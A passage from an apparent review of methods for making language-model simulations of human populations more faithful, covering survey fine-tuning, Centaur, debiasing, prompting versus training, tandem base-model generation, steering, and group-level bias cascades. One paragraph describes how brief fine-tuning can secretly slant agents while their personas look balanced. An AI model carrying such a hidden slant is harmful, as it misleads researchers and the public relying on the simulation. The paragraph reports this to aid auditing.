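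The remedy, Distribution Shift Alignment, adds a stage after the ordinary training. Suppose the sample contains only 12 retired rural women, too few to reveal much about their trust in government. It also contains many pairs of groups that differ only in whether they live in the country or a city, and in those pairs rural people score about a point lower all along the scale. The method takes the model's prediction for retired urban women, shifts it down by a point, and uses the result as the training target for retired rural women. Only the smaller group's prediction changes. The method calculates the shift by comparing the two groups' scores at each decile, so the shift can be larger at one end of the scale than at the other.

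This method brought Qwen3 4B to 0.106 and improved results for 94 to 99 per cent of groups. Huang and colleagues estimate that it reduces the real data needed for a given accuracy by 53 to 69 per cent, so 1,200 to 1,900 interviews would give the same accuracy as 4,000. The reduction is smaller once a survey is large enough to be reliable by itself. The method's justification also assumes that background characteristics are independent, so that living in the countryside, for instance, shifts trust by the same amount for everyone. Real characteristics interact, and the researchers show only that the method still worked on their data.

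The advantage carried over well to new questions, but less well to new countries. For new questions in countries in the training data, Qwen3 4B's distance was 0.058, compared with 0.073 with ordinary fine-tuning. It was 0.067 rather than 0.076 for familiar questions in new countries, and 0.071 rather than 0.077 when both were new. A shift between urban and rural areas in one country may not hold in another.

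Simple baselines remain relevant even when a model is fine-tuned on far more data. The simulator in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* is an open model with a few tens of billions of weights, fine-tuned on more than 12 million published group results from about 40 countries. It receives the national result for a question and predicts how a particular group's result differs. The paper includes unflattering comparisons, although its author founded the company that sells the model.

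On 278 held-out questions, almost all from survey series in the training data, the simulator's error, measured by total variation distance, was 0.0449. A conventional statistical model, which adds each group's typical departure from the national figure, had an error of 0.0509. Assuming that every group answers exactly as the country does gave an error of 0.0556. Training on 12 million distributions therefore reduced error by about a fifth compared with ignoring groups, and the statistical model achieved almost half of that reduction. The simulator did better at telling whether a group lies above or below the national figure, getting 84 per cent of the differences that exceeded sampling noise right, against 77 per cent for the statistical model.

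### Training on recorded behaviour

Survey training computes the loss on each question separately, so a model can learn the right share of answers to each one without learning which answers go together. None of these distance scores can detect this error. For example, a group might split evenly on gun control and evenly on abortion, with the same half taking the liberal side on both. A model could match the answers to both questions perfectly while producing agents who hold all four combinations of views equally often, so half of the agents would hold a combination that nobody in the group holds.

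Training on whole records of individual behaviour avoids this, because each choice comes after the same person's earlier choices. For *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) assembled transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, and fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B to predict those choices. They left the instructions and other text out of the loss so that the model learned only from what people did. The adapter had rank 8 and added 0.15 per cent to the model's weights, and training took five days on one graphics processor.

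For participants whose data was not used in training, fine-tuning lowered the average negative log-likelihood from 0.58 to 0.44, which means that the typical probability the model gave to a person's actual choice rose from 56 to 64 per cent. Models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments averaged 57 per cent, and Centaur beat them in all but one experiment.

The tests on new tasks vary in difficulty. In one, the researchers replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets but kept the structure of the experiment. Another had people choose repeatedly among three options with unknown rewards. The training data included experiments with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. A logic test was further from anything in training, and fine-tuning raised the typical probability of the actual answer from 15 to 19 per cent. The items came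 from the US law school admission test, and if they kept its usual five options, 19 per cent is about what blind guessing would give.

This unevenness supports the argument in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) that judging a fine-tuned model's performance requires a careful look at its training data. Binz and colleagues have since added an independent check with their larger collection, Psych-201. On tasks outside its training set, Centaur predicted people better by an average Cohen's d of 0.28. The standard error was 0.10, so the true effect could plausibly be between 0.1 and 0.5. Even the lower end would be a gain about as large as the 0.11 loss that ordinary instruction training causes.

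Centaur also behaved plausibly when it continued from its own choices instead of a person's, which is more relevant to simulated societies. In one experiment, some people repeat whatever was last rewarded, others plan ahead, and many do a bit of both. Centaur's simulated runs covered the same range, whereas a model of the average participant would have produced only the mixture. But Binz and colleagues report such runs for only three types of experiment, and the participants in most of them never spoke to anyone.

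Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, objects that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. This is a serious objection to Centaur as a theory of the mind, but it matters less to a researcher who only wants realistic agents, at least while the simulation stays close to the kinds of experiment in its training data. Beyond those experiments, the researcher has little help in judging when to stop trusting the model, because it predicts behaviour without explaining it.

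### Repairing one group or one prejudice

If a model's error is worst for a few groups, a researcher may want to limit retraining to those groups. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* tested this approach with 63 personas from China, Slovakia and the United States, using one World Values Survey question about how important God is in the respondent's life.

The Polish model Bielik 11B was worst at simulating Americans. Asked to answer a question about God as an American man in his thirties or forties with a medium level of education, it chose 5 on the ten-point scale about 90 per cent of the time, although 37 per cent of such men choose 10. The researchers took the five American personas with the largest reliable errors and trained the model on those groups' most common answers to 236 other questions. The distance fell for all five, by an average of 16.8 per cent. None of the training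 questions were about religion, so the model had learned something more general than the right answer to the question about God.

After fine-tuning, the model's answers moved up the scale for nearly all personas. This reduced error by 10.4 per cent for the Slovak personas, since Slovaks are fairly religious. But the Chinese are mostly secular, and error rose for 20 of the 23 Chinese personas, by an average of 50.2 per cent. It more than tripled for Chinese men over 65 with little education. The model's five worst personas were all American before training and all older Chinese people afterwards. The average change across the 58 personas outside the training set was small and not statistically significant, so a summary score would have hidden these increases.

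The same fine-tuning failed with the Chinese model Qwen3 4B. Training on its five worst Chinese personas made four of them worse, by up to 24 per cent. The model's smaller size and larger initial errors may explain the failure, but the experiment can't separate these explanations from others.

The contrast with SubPOP suggests that training on more varied groups could help. Suh and colleagues trained on 22 groups in equal numbers, and results improved for all of them. When the training data contains only religious Americans, raising every answer is an easy way to reduce the loss. If the data also included secular groups, raising their answers would increase the loss. The choice of training target may also matter, since the most common answer doesn't show how much people within a group disagree. These are reasonable guesses, but nobody has yet compared the two designs directly, and the Chinese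 result rests on a single survey question.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *I CAN DEBIAS*, targeted parts of the model instead of groups of people, to prevent prejudice rather than improve fidelity. In the kind of question they used, Daniel and Susan both get hard maths questions in a job interview, and the model has to say who is good at maths. The only justified answer is that the text doesn't give enough information to tell.

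They compared cases where a model gave the stereotyped answer with cases where it avoided it. For each neuron (here, one column of a weight matrix) in the attention layers, they measured how much the model's internal state changed when they set that neuron to zero. They selected neurons whose effect was similar across all cases of the same kind but different between the stereotyped and fair cases. These neurons held less than 2 per cent of the model's weights.

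Switching these neurons off cut the share of fair answers by about 95 per cent and scores on other tasks by a third, so the neurons evidently affect more than fairness. When Zhang and colleagues trained only these neurons, the share of fair answers rose from 71 to 97 per cent in Mistral 7B, from 67 to 97 per cent in one Llama model and from 76 to 98 per cent in another. General ability rose very slightly in all three.

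The training set had to include questions with enough information to answer, such as a version in which Daniel gets every question wrong and Susan gets the job. Without them, the models learned to refuse everything. Even successful fine-tuning could make a simulation less realistic, because real people often do jump to conclusions about Daniel and Susan. The study did not test personas, so it doesn't show whether the trained models could still play someone prejudiced.

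### What it costs

**Lost abilities** are the most familiar drawback of fine-tuning, but they are not inevitable. Centaur kept its scores on general benchmarks and improved on some, despite five days of training. When Zhang and colleagues retrained all of a model's weights on their bias questions, it answered nearly all of them correctly, but its general score fell to about 30 per cent. Training only small adapters or selected neurons limits the damage, and varied training data probably helps too. The European simulator's developer mixed ordinary conversation into part of the training.

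**Overfitting to the format** is harder to notice because the usual test has the same format as the training. In Zhang and colleagues' study, an ordinary adapter did as well as neuron tuning on multiple-choice bias questions, but in open-ended writing it made all three models less fair than before training, lowering their scores by 1.4 to 4.5 per cent. An earlier version of the European simulator had a similar problem with a transit operator's survey of a kind it had not been trained on. Using the overall result for every group would have given an error of 0.051, but the simulator's adjustments raised it to 0.062. The developer now uses a rule, fitted to half of a survey's questions, that discards the model's adjustments where they don't help. The rule can be fitted only if real answers to those questions have already been collected.

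Fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to wording when the prompt format stays the same. Huang and colleagues rephrased their prompts in four ways and measured how much the predicted distributions changed. The changes were roughly 7 to 20 times smaller after ordinary fine-tuning than with plain prompting.

Survey data is scarce for the people who most need better representation. The cultural study had to drop nine of its 72 planned personas because fewer than ten people in the survey fitted each one. When surveys have barely reached a group, researchers can't train a model on its answers or check the result. Where data is available, adding more helps less and less. Training on a quarter of SubPOP gave Llama 2 and Mistral models 72 to 78 per cent of the improvement they got from the whole set. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data, or about 80,000 questions, would bring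 Mistral 7B to a distance of 0.07, still more than twice the human floor.

Trained weights also preserve the **opinions of a particular period**. Suh and colleagues leave changing opinions as an open question. The European simulator partly avoids the problem by taking the current national figure as an input, so only its estimate of group differences can go out of date. On surveys from after the release of its underlying model, it still beat the national figure, with a distance of 0.0458 against 0.0506. But adding each group's last published difference to the new national figure did better, at 0.0405. The old differences had evidently changed little, and the simulator reproduced them less precisely than a lookup would. A model that has to supply the level of opinion from its weights would be more affected by changes in opinion.

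Fine-tuning also makes it easy to slant agents on purpose. Taubenfeld and colleagues needed only 2,000 machine-written answers and a short training run. They warn that people could use such methods to spread biased content without declaring it, and recommend that developers document the purpose of any fine-tuning and audit the results. A slanted model in a simulation would be hard to spot from the published materials, because the personas would look balanced, as they did in the debates, while every agent leaned the same way. Asking an agent with no political persona about the topic before the simulation would expose a crude slant, but not one that appeared only with certain personas.

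### Do better survey answers carry over to conversation?

No one appears to have published a test of whether a model trained on survey answers also behaves more realistically in conversation. Suh and colleagues, Huang and colleagues and the European study all scored answer distributions. Huang and colleagues say their method is untested on free text.

The closest evidence comes from Chuang and colleagues, who trained three small models on real conversations. Each training example paired what an agent would have in memory at one point in a group discussion (the participant's background, starting opinion and everything said so far) with the message the participant wrote next. After training on 565 groups, the agents' stances were closer to those of the people they replaced, and the agents converged less strongly. Both changes held for new groups of people and for topics that had not appeared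 in training. The agents still differed from people in how they changed their minds.

Fine-tuning can make discussions more realistic when the training data consists of discussions, but there is good reason to doubt that survey data would do the same. Fine-tuning on SubPOP's survey data trains the probability of a single answer letter after each question, and a model can get the letter right without arguing like the person who would choose it. Similarly, post-trained models can estimate a group's opinions well and still fail to express them when playing its members.

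Training on survey data may not fix drift, because the debating agents moved towards whatever default the model had. Even if training made that default match the average American exactly, agents at both ends of the political scale might still move towards the average as they talked, and a divided population would then look moderate. Accurate first answers would reduce instantiation failure but would not prevent this drift.

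A suitable test already exists for prompted agents. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) used records from a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll, in which a panel of citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. The panel gave its opinions at the start, after reading about the issue, and after three days of discussion. The researchers built 498 agents from the first survey and had them debate in groups of six. The agents matched neither the panel's opening opinions nor its later changes. Repeating the simulation with a survey-trained model would show whether training corrects the opening opinions, the later changes, or both.

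## When is prompting the better choice, and when is fine-tuning?

Studies of prompting and studies of fine-tuning usually use different models, questions and scoring, so comparing their figures can't show which method is better. Three studies each tested both methods on the same task. Prompting did better in one, fine-tuning did better in another, and the third had a split result. Which method did better seems to have depended on what the researchers counted as a good answer and how closely the training examples resembled the test.

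### A benchmark that prompting won

*BiasFreeBench* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of making a model's answers less prejudiced. The aim was to prevent harm, and none of the models simulated a person.

The first test had 15,678 questions that don't give enough information to answer. In one, a person who jogs after work shares an office with a person who uses a wheelchair, and the model is asked who is productive. Llama 3.1 8B chose the jogger. The prompt lists only the two people as options, so the model has to answer "can't tell" without being offered that option. The score is the share of answers that avoid the stereotype, so "can't tell" and the reversed stereotype both get full credit.

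The second test used 10,195 conversations of five turns each. Three automatic judges voted on whether the model's last reply was biased, and a refusal counted as unbiased.

The table shows the results, in per cent, for Qwen2.5 7B, one of the seven models. The last column gives the share of unbiased replies in the conversations.

| Method | What it does | Stereotype | Reversed stereotype | Can't tell | Unbiased in conversation |
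|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55.7 | 33.4 | 10.9 | 58.8 |
| *Prompting* | | | | | |
| Warning | Names the bias to avoid | 53.3 | 36.7 | 10.0 | 94.2 |
| Self-check | Asks for a second answer without bias | 41.6 | 30.2 | 28.2 | 84.1 |
| Rewriting | Has the model rewrite the question first | 19.3 | 12.4 | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| Reasoning | Asks for step-by-step thought about avoiding bias | 12.8 | 9.6 | 77.6 | 95.2 |
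| *Training* | | | | | |
| Examples | Trains on counter-stereotypical sentences | 55.6 | 33.5 | 10.9 | 65.7 |
| Preferences | Trains the model to prefer those sentences to stereotyped ones | 56.6 | 33.1 | 10.3 | 59.6 |
| Subtraction | Trains a biased copy, then subtracts the change from the weights | 35.4 | 21.7 | 42.8 | 63.8 |
| Safety training | Rewards helpful answers and penalises harmful ones | 61.3 | 37.8 | 1.0 | 44.4 |

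On all six models that received both kinds of treatment, the prompting methods scored higher on average than the training methods in both tests. Subtraction was the most effective training method on the ambiguous questions and beat every prompt on one DeepSeek model. But it also reduced accuracy the most, by 11 to 23 percentage points on a reading test and by 13 to 34 on a test of cause and effect across four models. The other training methods changed these scores by no more than three points.

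The middle columns show that the gains came from Qwen2.5 declining to choose more often, and that the successful methods hardly changed whom it favoured. When it did name a person, it chose the stereotyped one 57 to 63 per cent of the time, whichever method the researchers used. The questions on which it still named someone may have been the ones with the strongest stereotypes, which would hide some improvement. Other models did not always follow this pattern. After a self-check, GPT-4o mini chose the reversed stereotype more often than the stereotype.

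As with the questions about Daniel and Susan, a perfect score could make a simulation less realistic, because many real people would name someone.

The training methods were also at a disadvantage, because three of them used sentence pairs from another dataset that don't teach a model to say it lacks information. In one pair, for example, a physicist getting ready for work turns out to be a young woman instead of an older white man. Xu and colleagues suggest instead that models give the text of a prompt priority over what their weights contain, and that biases are too scattered in the weights to remove cleanly. Both explanations may be partly right, but Zhang and colleagues showed that training can work on this kind of task, using examples that matched their test.

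Prompting worked better on larger versions of Qwen2.5 than on smaller ones, while the effect of training stayed about the same across sizes. Preference training on gender stereotypes alone reduced other biases about as well as training on every type, so a narrow training set may be enough if it contains contrasting answers.

The warning raised the score on the ambiguous questions by about 10 to 20 percentage points in five models but hardly changed it in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. In conversation, it helped all seven models, by 12 to 35 points. The warning came at the end of the user's question, so the test can't show whether its effect would last.

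### Matching single answers and the links between them

Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, tested fidelity instead, comparing persona prompts with the OpinionGPT adapters. The adapters' training text came from Reddit forums where members of one group answer questions, such as "AskAGerman". Both methods used the same small model, Phi-3 Mini, which answered 193 World Values Survey questions 500 times each for ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives.

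On single questions, fine-tuning brought the answer distributions closer to the human ones for all ten groups and outperformed persona prompting for eight of them. Persona prompts made the answers too uniform, often reducing them to a single option, while the fine-tuned adapters often exaggerated disagreement within a group.

The researchers then checked whether simulated answers to different questions were related in the same way as people's answers. They averaged each group's answers to each question, then calculated the correlation between every pair of questions across groups. For example, if groups that value religion more also tend to respect authority more, those two questions have a positive correlation. The 175 questions with ordered answers form 15,225 pairs, and the researchers compared the simulated correlations with the human ones.

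| | Pattern across questions | Typical error | Pattern across 12 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompts | 0.158 | 0.679 | 0.240 |
| OpinionGPT | 0.090 | 0.638 | −0.018 |
| Shuffled human answers | −0.004 | 0.849 | 0.001 |
| Two halves of the human sample | 0.999 | 0.006 | 0.997 |

In the two "pattern" columns, a score of 1 would mean that the simulated correlations rise and fall exactly as the human ones do. Persona prompting scored higher than the adapters, but its score of 0.158 means that the simulated pattern accounts for only about 2.5 per cent of the variation in the human one. The adapters had the smaller typical error across questions, so the ranking depends on the measure. Neither method is good enough for studying how attitudes are related.

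Williams and colleagues suggest that separate adapters let the groups' answers diverge, whereas a single prompted model answers for all groups from shared knowledge. The training data may matter as much. Reddit users are young and mostly write in English, and their posts are not survey answers, so the result is weak evidence about models trained directly on polls, as in SubPOP. The test also compares group averages, and the model gave each answer separately, so there were no simulated individuals whose views could be checked for consistency.

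### A forecasting bias that warnings only reduced

Fine-tuning clearly outperformed prompting in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). The study covers numerical forecasts, not social agents, so its figures don't carry over to simulated people. The comparison is still useful because the forecasting task has a known right answer.

The researchers generated series of numbers by the rule

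$$x_t = \rho\,x_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise and $\rho$ sets how much of each value carries over to the next. They showed Qwen3 32B 40 values at a time and asked for the next two. Each new value led the model to revise its earlier forecast. To see whether the revisions were too large, they estimated $b$ in

$$\text{forecast error} = a + b \times \text{revision}.$$

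With $b = -0.456$, when the model raises its forecast by 10, the result is on average 4.6 below the new forecast. The model overreacts, as people did in the original experiment.

In a second task, the model forecast monthly returns for companies in the S&P 500. The last column of the table shows how much weight it gave to the latest month's return.

| | $b$ when $\rho = 0$ | $b$ when $\rho = 1$ | Weight on last month's return |
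|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | −0.456 | −0.260 | 0.394 |
| "You are a sophisticated rational investor." | −0.472 | −0.255 | 0.430 |
| Warning that explains the bias | −0.438 | −0.150 | 0.234 |
| Fine-tuned | −0.073 | −0.027 | −0.120 |

Telling the model to be rational did not reduce its overreaction. A warning in the prompt reduced it by between 4 and 51 per cent, depending on $\rho$, but the overreaction remained statistically significant at every value of $\rho$. After fine-tuning on about 30,000 examples that used the mathematically best forecast as the target, the remaining overreaction was small and no longer statistically significant.

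Training seems to have overcorrected the stock forecasts. After a month in which a share gained 10 per cent, the untrained model raised its next forecast by 3.9 percentage points and the trained model lowered it by 1.2. Actual returns in the same period were only about 0.5 points lower. Training still brought the forecasts much closer to actual returns than the warning did.

A researcher simulating human investors might want to keep the overreaction, because people overreact too. Gao and colleagues used training to remove a bias relative to the best forecast, so their trained model would probably simulate the people in the original experiment less accurately than the untrained one.

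### Why the winners differ

The three studies score success differently. *BiasFreeBench* gives full marks for declining to guess, Williams and colleagues reward answers distributed like those of a population, and Gao and colleagues reward the best forecast. A method that makes agents more cautious can therefore score well on *BiasFreeBench* but poorly on the measure Williams and colleagues use.

Post-trained models can already say that a question lacks information, and a prompt can get them to do so. But a warning against overreaction in a prompt doesn't specify how large a model's revision should be, while thousands of worked examples do. So prompting is likely to suffice when the model already has the required behaviour and needs a cue. Fine-tuning has the advantage when researchers have many examples of the right answer and will use the model on similar questions. This rule rests on only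 three direct comparisons, which differ in their models and training data, but it fits the success of training on real survey answers.

### Changing the model that writes

Researchers can also replace the post-trained model that plays the agent with a base model. Kang and colleagues tested models on conversations in which one person plans a trip with a private list of wishes. When the other speaker asked how they were, the human and the base model both said they were fine and thanked the speaker. The post-trained model immediately asked for places that were careful about Covid and had outdoor seating. An automatic annotator found 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per message from post-trained models, compared with 0.9 from people and 0.9 to 1.2 from base models. Part of this gap arises because post-trained models repeat their instructions almost verbatim, which makes their wishes easier for the annotator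 to detect.

Base models write more like people but sometimes wander off the subject. Kang and colleagues' tandem method tries to keep the first quality and limit the second:

1. A base model continues the conversation several times, which produces a set of candidate messages.
2. A post-trained model reads the conversation and judges which candidates fit.
3. It returns one candidate word for word. It may not edit the message, so its own style can't enter the text.

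In the main version, Mistral 24B's base model wrote and Qwen3 14B selected. The first column of results below compares the order of conversational moves, such as requesting and informing, over three turns with the order in human conversations (0 is a perfect match). The second compares Reddit replies with human ones (1 is a perfect match). The third estimates how many of eight replies to the same message differ in meaning.

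| | Difference in moves | Similarity on Reddit | Different replies out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base model alone | 0.330 | 0.966 | 6.2 |
| Tandem | 0.280 | 0.934 | 5.4 |
| Post-trained Mistral alone | 0.346 | 0.900 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 14B alone | 0.389 | 0.777 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3 14B selecting from its own replies | – | 0.727 | 3.1 |

Kang and colleagues describe the tandem method as best overall for accuracy and diversity. That holds for the order of moves, but on Reddit the base model alone was slightly better on both measures. In the control (last row), selection did not improve Qwen3's own replies, so the tandem's realism must come mostly from the base model.

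A selector could also bring back the politeness that the base model was meant to avoid. Suppose 30 per cent of a base model's candidate messages are hostile, which matches the population, and the selector rejects hostile messages whenever it has an alternative. With eight independent candidates, it would post a hostile one only when all eight were hostile, which has probability $0.3^8$, or about 1 in 15,000. The forum would be almost free of hostility even though no message had been edited. Kang and colleagues suggest that the selector could filter out harmful text or enforce community standards. That would help prevent harm but make the simulation less faithful.

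The tests covered only the next message in a conversation whose earlier turns were fixed in advance. They don't show whether tandem agents would stay in character if the earlier turns included messages they had generated themselves.

### Steering the activations

Another option is to add a direction to the model's activations, as Jeong and colleagues did to make agents sound more like users. Fan (2026) tried this on 100 simulated people run on Llama 3.1 8B in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* In the prompt version, each agent wrote about a time when it felt grateful or lacked control, then answered questions about its state. In the steering version, the agent skipped the writing, and the program added the average difference between activations for emotional and comparison texts by real participants.

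Steering toward gratitude at one strength had about the same effect on reported feelings as the writing task, but steering toward a lack of control had a larger effect than the task even at the weakest setting. At the highest strength, only 72 to 77 per cent of outputs were usable. Even without steering, skipping the writing task changed some answers. The study concerned passing moods, so it doesn't show that steering could correct a lasting bias. For now, a prompt is easier to control than steering.

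### Choosing a method

In the table, M marks an entry that rests on measurement and R one that rests on reasoning about how the method works.

| | Prompting | Fine-tuning | Choosing or combining models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Any model (R) | Usually needs the weights (R) | Needs a base model, which leading companies don't release (R) |
| Data | A persona; interviews or past answers help if they cover the topic (M) | Many real answers or conversations (M) | No training data (R) |
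| Cost | Little to set up; the longest debiasing prompt used nearly six times as many tokens as a warning (M) | A few hundred dollars for a model with 32 billion weights (M) | Several drafts and a selection for every message (R) |
| Many turns | Fades; specific corrections slow the loss (M) | Changes the default, but agents can drift towards the new one (M) | Long runs untested; errors could build up (R) |
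| New topics | Weak where the persona has no relevant information (M) | Good on similar survey questions, weaker in new countries (M) | Base models did well in several kinds of conversation (M) |
| Side effects | Caricature and uniform answers (M) | Lost abilities; larger errors for some untrained groups (M) | Off-topic messages (M); a selector may remove unpopular views (R) |
| Reversibility | Delete the text (R) | Remove the adapter, if the original weights remain (R) | Switch models (R) |

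Suppose a newspaper wants to estimate, in a one-off poll, how American Catholics would answer six new questions about housing. It can prompt a strong post-trained model for the percentages directly, since it doesn't need simulated people who can hold a conversation. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that most post-trained models did better at estimating percentages than at playing individuals. The prompt should include the group's published answers to related questions. In the European study, two Claude models given a few examples predicted answers to new questions more accurately than a specially trained simulator.

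If the newspaper uses personas instead, giving them more background won't necessarily help. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) tested personas built from different shares of the General Social Survey's questions. The error was about 0.18 with 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the questions and 0.163 with 80 per cent, with wide variation between runs. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that personas work best on contested questions, where people's answers vary most.

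Before trusting the estimate, the newspaper should test the prompt on housing questions with known results and compare its error with the error from using the national figure. If the prompt does no better, fine-tuning is worth considering, because the necessary data exist for a well-surveyed group. For six questions, though, preparing that data may cost more than a small human poll. Neither method is reliable enough if the article depends on how views on housing relate to views on immigration.

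For a month-long forum, the choice between prompting and fine-tuning rests mostly on reasoning, because nobody appears to have compared the methods over a month, and Leins and colleagues' test of reminders ended after 28 turns. The agents have to write like people and keep their views while reading each other's posts, so the choice of writing model matters more than in a poll. If records of similar discussions exist, fine-tuning on them is the best-supported start, because Chuang and colleagues found that it made agents converge less. Without such records, a tandem is a reasonable choice. Training on survey data alone is risky, since its benefits may not carry over to conversation.

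Simulations would still need prompting to keep agents consistent with their personas. A program could regularly compare each agent's recent posts with its persona and, where they differ, add a specific correction to the prompt. It should use the persona as the standard, not the agent's early posts.

A tandem would also be expensive at this scale. A thousand agents posting five times a day for 30 days write 150,000 messages, so generating eight candidates for each would mean 1.2 million drafts. A short trial with a few dozen agents would show whether the extra realism justifies the cost. The team should also save the rejected drafts, because comparing them with the posted messages would show whether the selector was removing hostility. If the public will read the forum, the team can filter what readers see and leave the agents' own record unfiltered, so that the filter doesn't change how the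 agents react to each other.

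## Can a group go wrong when each agent looks right?

Most tests of simulated people compare them with real people one answer at a time. But a researcher who simulates a forum or an election usually wants to know what the whole group will do, and how that would change under a different rule. A simulation can get this wrong even when each agent's answers are accurate. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves this with two small invented examples.

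Zheng and colleagues divide a social process into steps, using a scheme sociologists call Coleman's boat. A social condition, such as a new rule, shapes what individuals believe and want. Those beliefs and aims lead to actions, which combine into an outcome for the group. A simulation can go wrong when beliefs turn into actions or when actions combine, and later steps can enlarge an early error. They call this a bias cascade.

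In the first example, a treatment raises the share of people who think cooperation benefits them from 25 to 75 per cent. The simulated agents have the same beliefs as the people in both conditions. People cooperate only when they think it benefits them, so their cooperation rate also rises from 25 to 75 per cent. The agents always cooperate, as a model might after post-training has made it agreeable, so their rate is 100 per cent in both conditions. A survey of beliefs would find no difference between the people and the agents, even though the treatment changes only the people's behaviour.

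The second example is a game for two players. Each picks 0 or 1 at random, then picks again, and they succeed if their second picks match. Player 1 always repeats the first pick. Without the treatment, player 2 does the same, and the players match half the time. The treatment shows player 2 what player 1 picked. A human player 2 copies it, so the players always match, but the simulated player 2 picks the other number, so they never match. Every player, human or simulated, still picks 1 half the time in both rounds and both conditions. The simulation would therefore look perfect in a comparison of how often people and agents choose each option, even though the treatment makes simulated players match less often and human players match more often.

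Both examples show only that such failures are possible. The second also depends on an incomplete test of the individual agent. A researcher would spot the contrarian at once by telling a single agent what the other player had picked and asking for its next move. An agent can look right because its average answers are right, even though it reacts wrongly to others.

### Thirty experiments on simulated groups

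To see how often this happens in practice, Zheng and colleagues built REFLEX, a set of 30 simulated experiments based on classic studies of human groups. Each experiment has two conditions that differ in one factor, such as whether players can punish each other. For each experiment, eight models read a description and predicted whether the factor would raise or lower the outcome. Each model also played all the participants, often eight agents over eight rounds, with each agent seeing only what a participant in its position would see.

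The score is the share of results that go in the same direction as the human study, minus the share that go in the opposite direction. A perfect model scores 1 and coin-flipping scores 0. The best model, GLM-5.3, scored 0.847 for prediction (0.920 − 0.073) but 0.453 for simulation (0.660 − 0.207). In simulation, it got on average about 20 of the 30 effects right, reversed six and showed no effect in four. The other seven models scored between 0.140 and 0.307 for simulation, and all eight scored higher for prediction than for simulation.

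The table shows single runs of three experiments.

| Factor | Effect in people | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Players can pay to punish those who contribute little | Contributions rise | Final contributions were 56% of the maximum with punishment and 0% without |
| A comment starts with one upvote | Later readers upvote it more | All 12 readers upvoted it, whatever its starting score |
| Friends are clustered, not randomly linked | A new behaviour spreads further | Half of the agents who heard of it adopted it in both networks, but 8 of 14 heard of it in the clustered network and all 14 in the random one |

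The upvoting failure resembles the first proof, and testing a single reader would have revealed it. The failure in the clustered network could occur only in a group, because it depended on how the agents were connected. Four agents linked one neighbourhood to the rest, and when they declined to adopt the behaviour, nobody beyond them heard of it.

The simulated environments can produce the human result. Zheng and colleagues tested this by replacing the language model agents with simple rules, which GLM-5.3 wrote in one attempt with full knowledge of how each environment worked. The rules scored 0.853.

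The prediction scores may be too high, though, because all 30 experiments come from published studies. A model may remember the result of a famous experiment without understanding why people behaved as they did. The simulation scores also depend heavily on the prompt. Rewording the general instruction to the agents shifted GLM-5.3's score between 0.220 and 0.593, a range almost as wide as the gap between prediction and simulation. Even with the best wording, its simulation score stayed well below the prediction score.

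There is stronger evidence that the simulations fail than that a cascade causes the failure. Zheng and colleagues graded each experiment from 1 to 4 by the number of steps between the factor and the outcome. Simulations did worse when there were more steps, but with large exceptions. One experiment in the longest category scored a perfect 1.000 across the eight models, while one in the second-shortest scored −0.800. They acknowledge that they cannot see at which step an error enters, because that would take complete records of how people acted in both conditions.

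### How a group acquires a preference its members lack

The steps are easier to follow in a simpler game. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) used the naming game, a long-standing method for studying how people and computer programs come to share a word. The paper did not present its agents as stand-ins for people, and the agents had no personas.

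A typical group had 24 agents, all run on the same model. At each step, the program picked two at random, and each chose a letter from the same list. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent's prompt listed its last five encounters and included an instruction to maximise its own score. The prompt didn't mention a wider group, so no agent had a reason to seek a letter that everyone would use. The groups still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models.

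Some letters won much more often than others, though all should have had the same chance. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues cut the list to two letters, Q and M, and recorded how Llama 3.1 70B chose after each short history. With no history, it chose M 50.8 per cent of the time, not significantly different from half even in 10,000 trials. It nearly always repeated its letter after a match and switched to its partner's after a mismatch.

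The short run below uses these measured probabilities, with four agents and pairings chosen for illustration. In the first round A meets B and C meets D, and both pairs fail to match. All four agents then switch letters. In the second round A meets C and B meets D, and both pairs fail again.

| Agent | Round 1: played, saw | Round 2: played, saw | Chance of playing M next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Q, M | M, Q | 54.9% |
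| B | M, Q | Q, M | 84.8% |
| C | M, Q | Q, M | 84.8% |
| D | Q, M | M, Q | 54.9% |

At this point each agent has played each letter once and seen each letter once. All four now lean towards M, whereas with an unbiased model A and D would lean towards Q as strongly as B and C leaned towards M. The chance that all four play M next is $0.549^2 \times 0.848^2$, or about 22 per cent, compared with $0.451^2 \times 0.152^2$, or about 0.5 per cent, for Q. After a unanimous round, the group would probably stay with that letter, because agents keep a letter that has just worked.

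The outcome still depends partly on chance. If the program had paired A with D and B with C in the second round, A and D would have agreed on M, and B and C on Q. The group would have been split between two letters, each with two firm supporters.

Averaged over the likely histories, the probability of M was 50.8 per cent in an agent's first encounter, 48.7 in its second and 56.3 in its third. After that, agents meet M more often, so they match on it more often and keep it. The effect does not require post-training. When given random strings between which it had no initial preference, the base version of Llama 3.1 70B strongly favoured one by the second encounter.

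Collective bias therefore has a source in the individual agent, but researchers miss it when they test the agent with an empty memory, because the bias appears when the agent has a history of interactions with the group.

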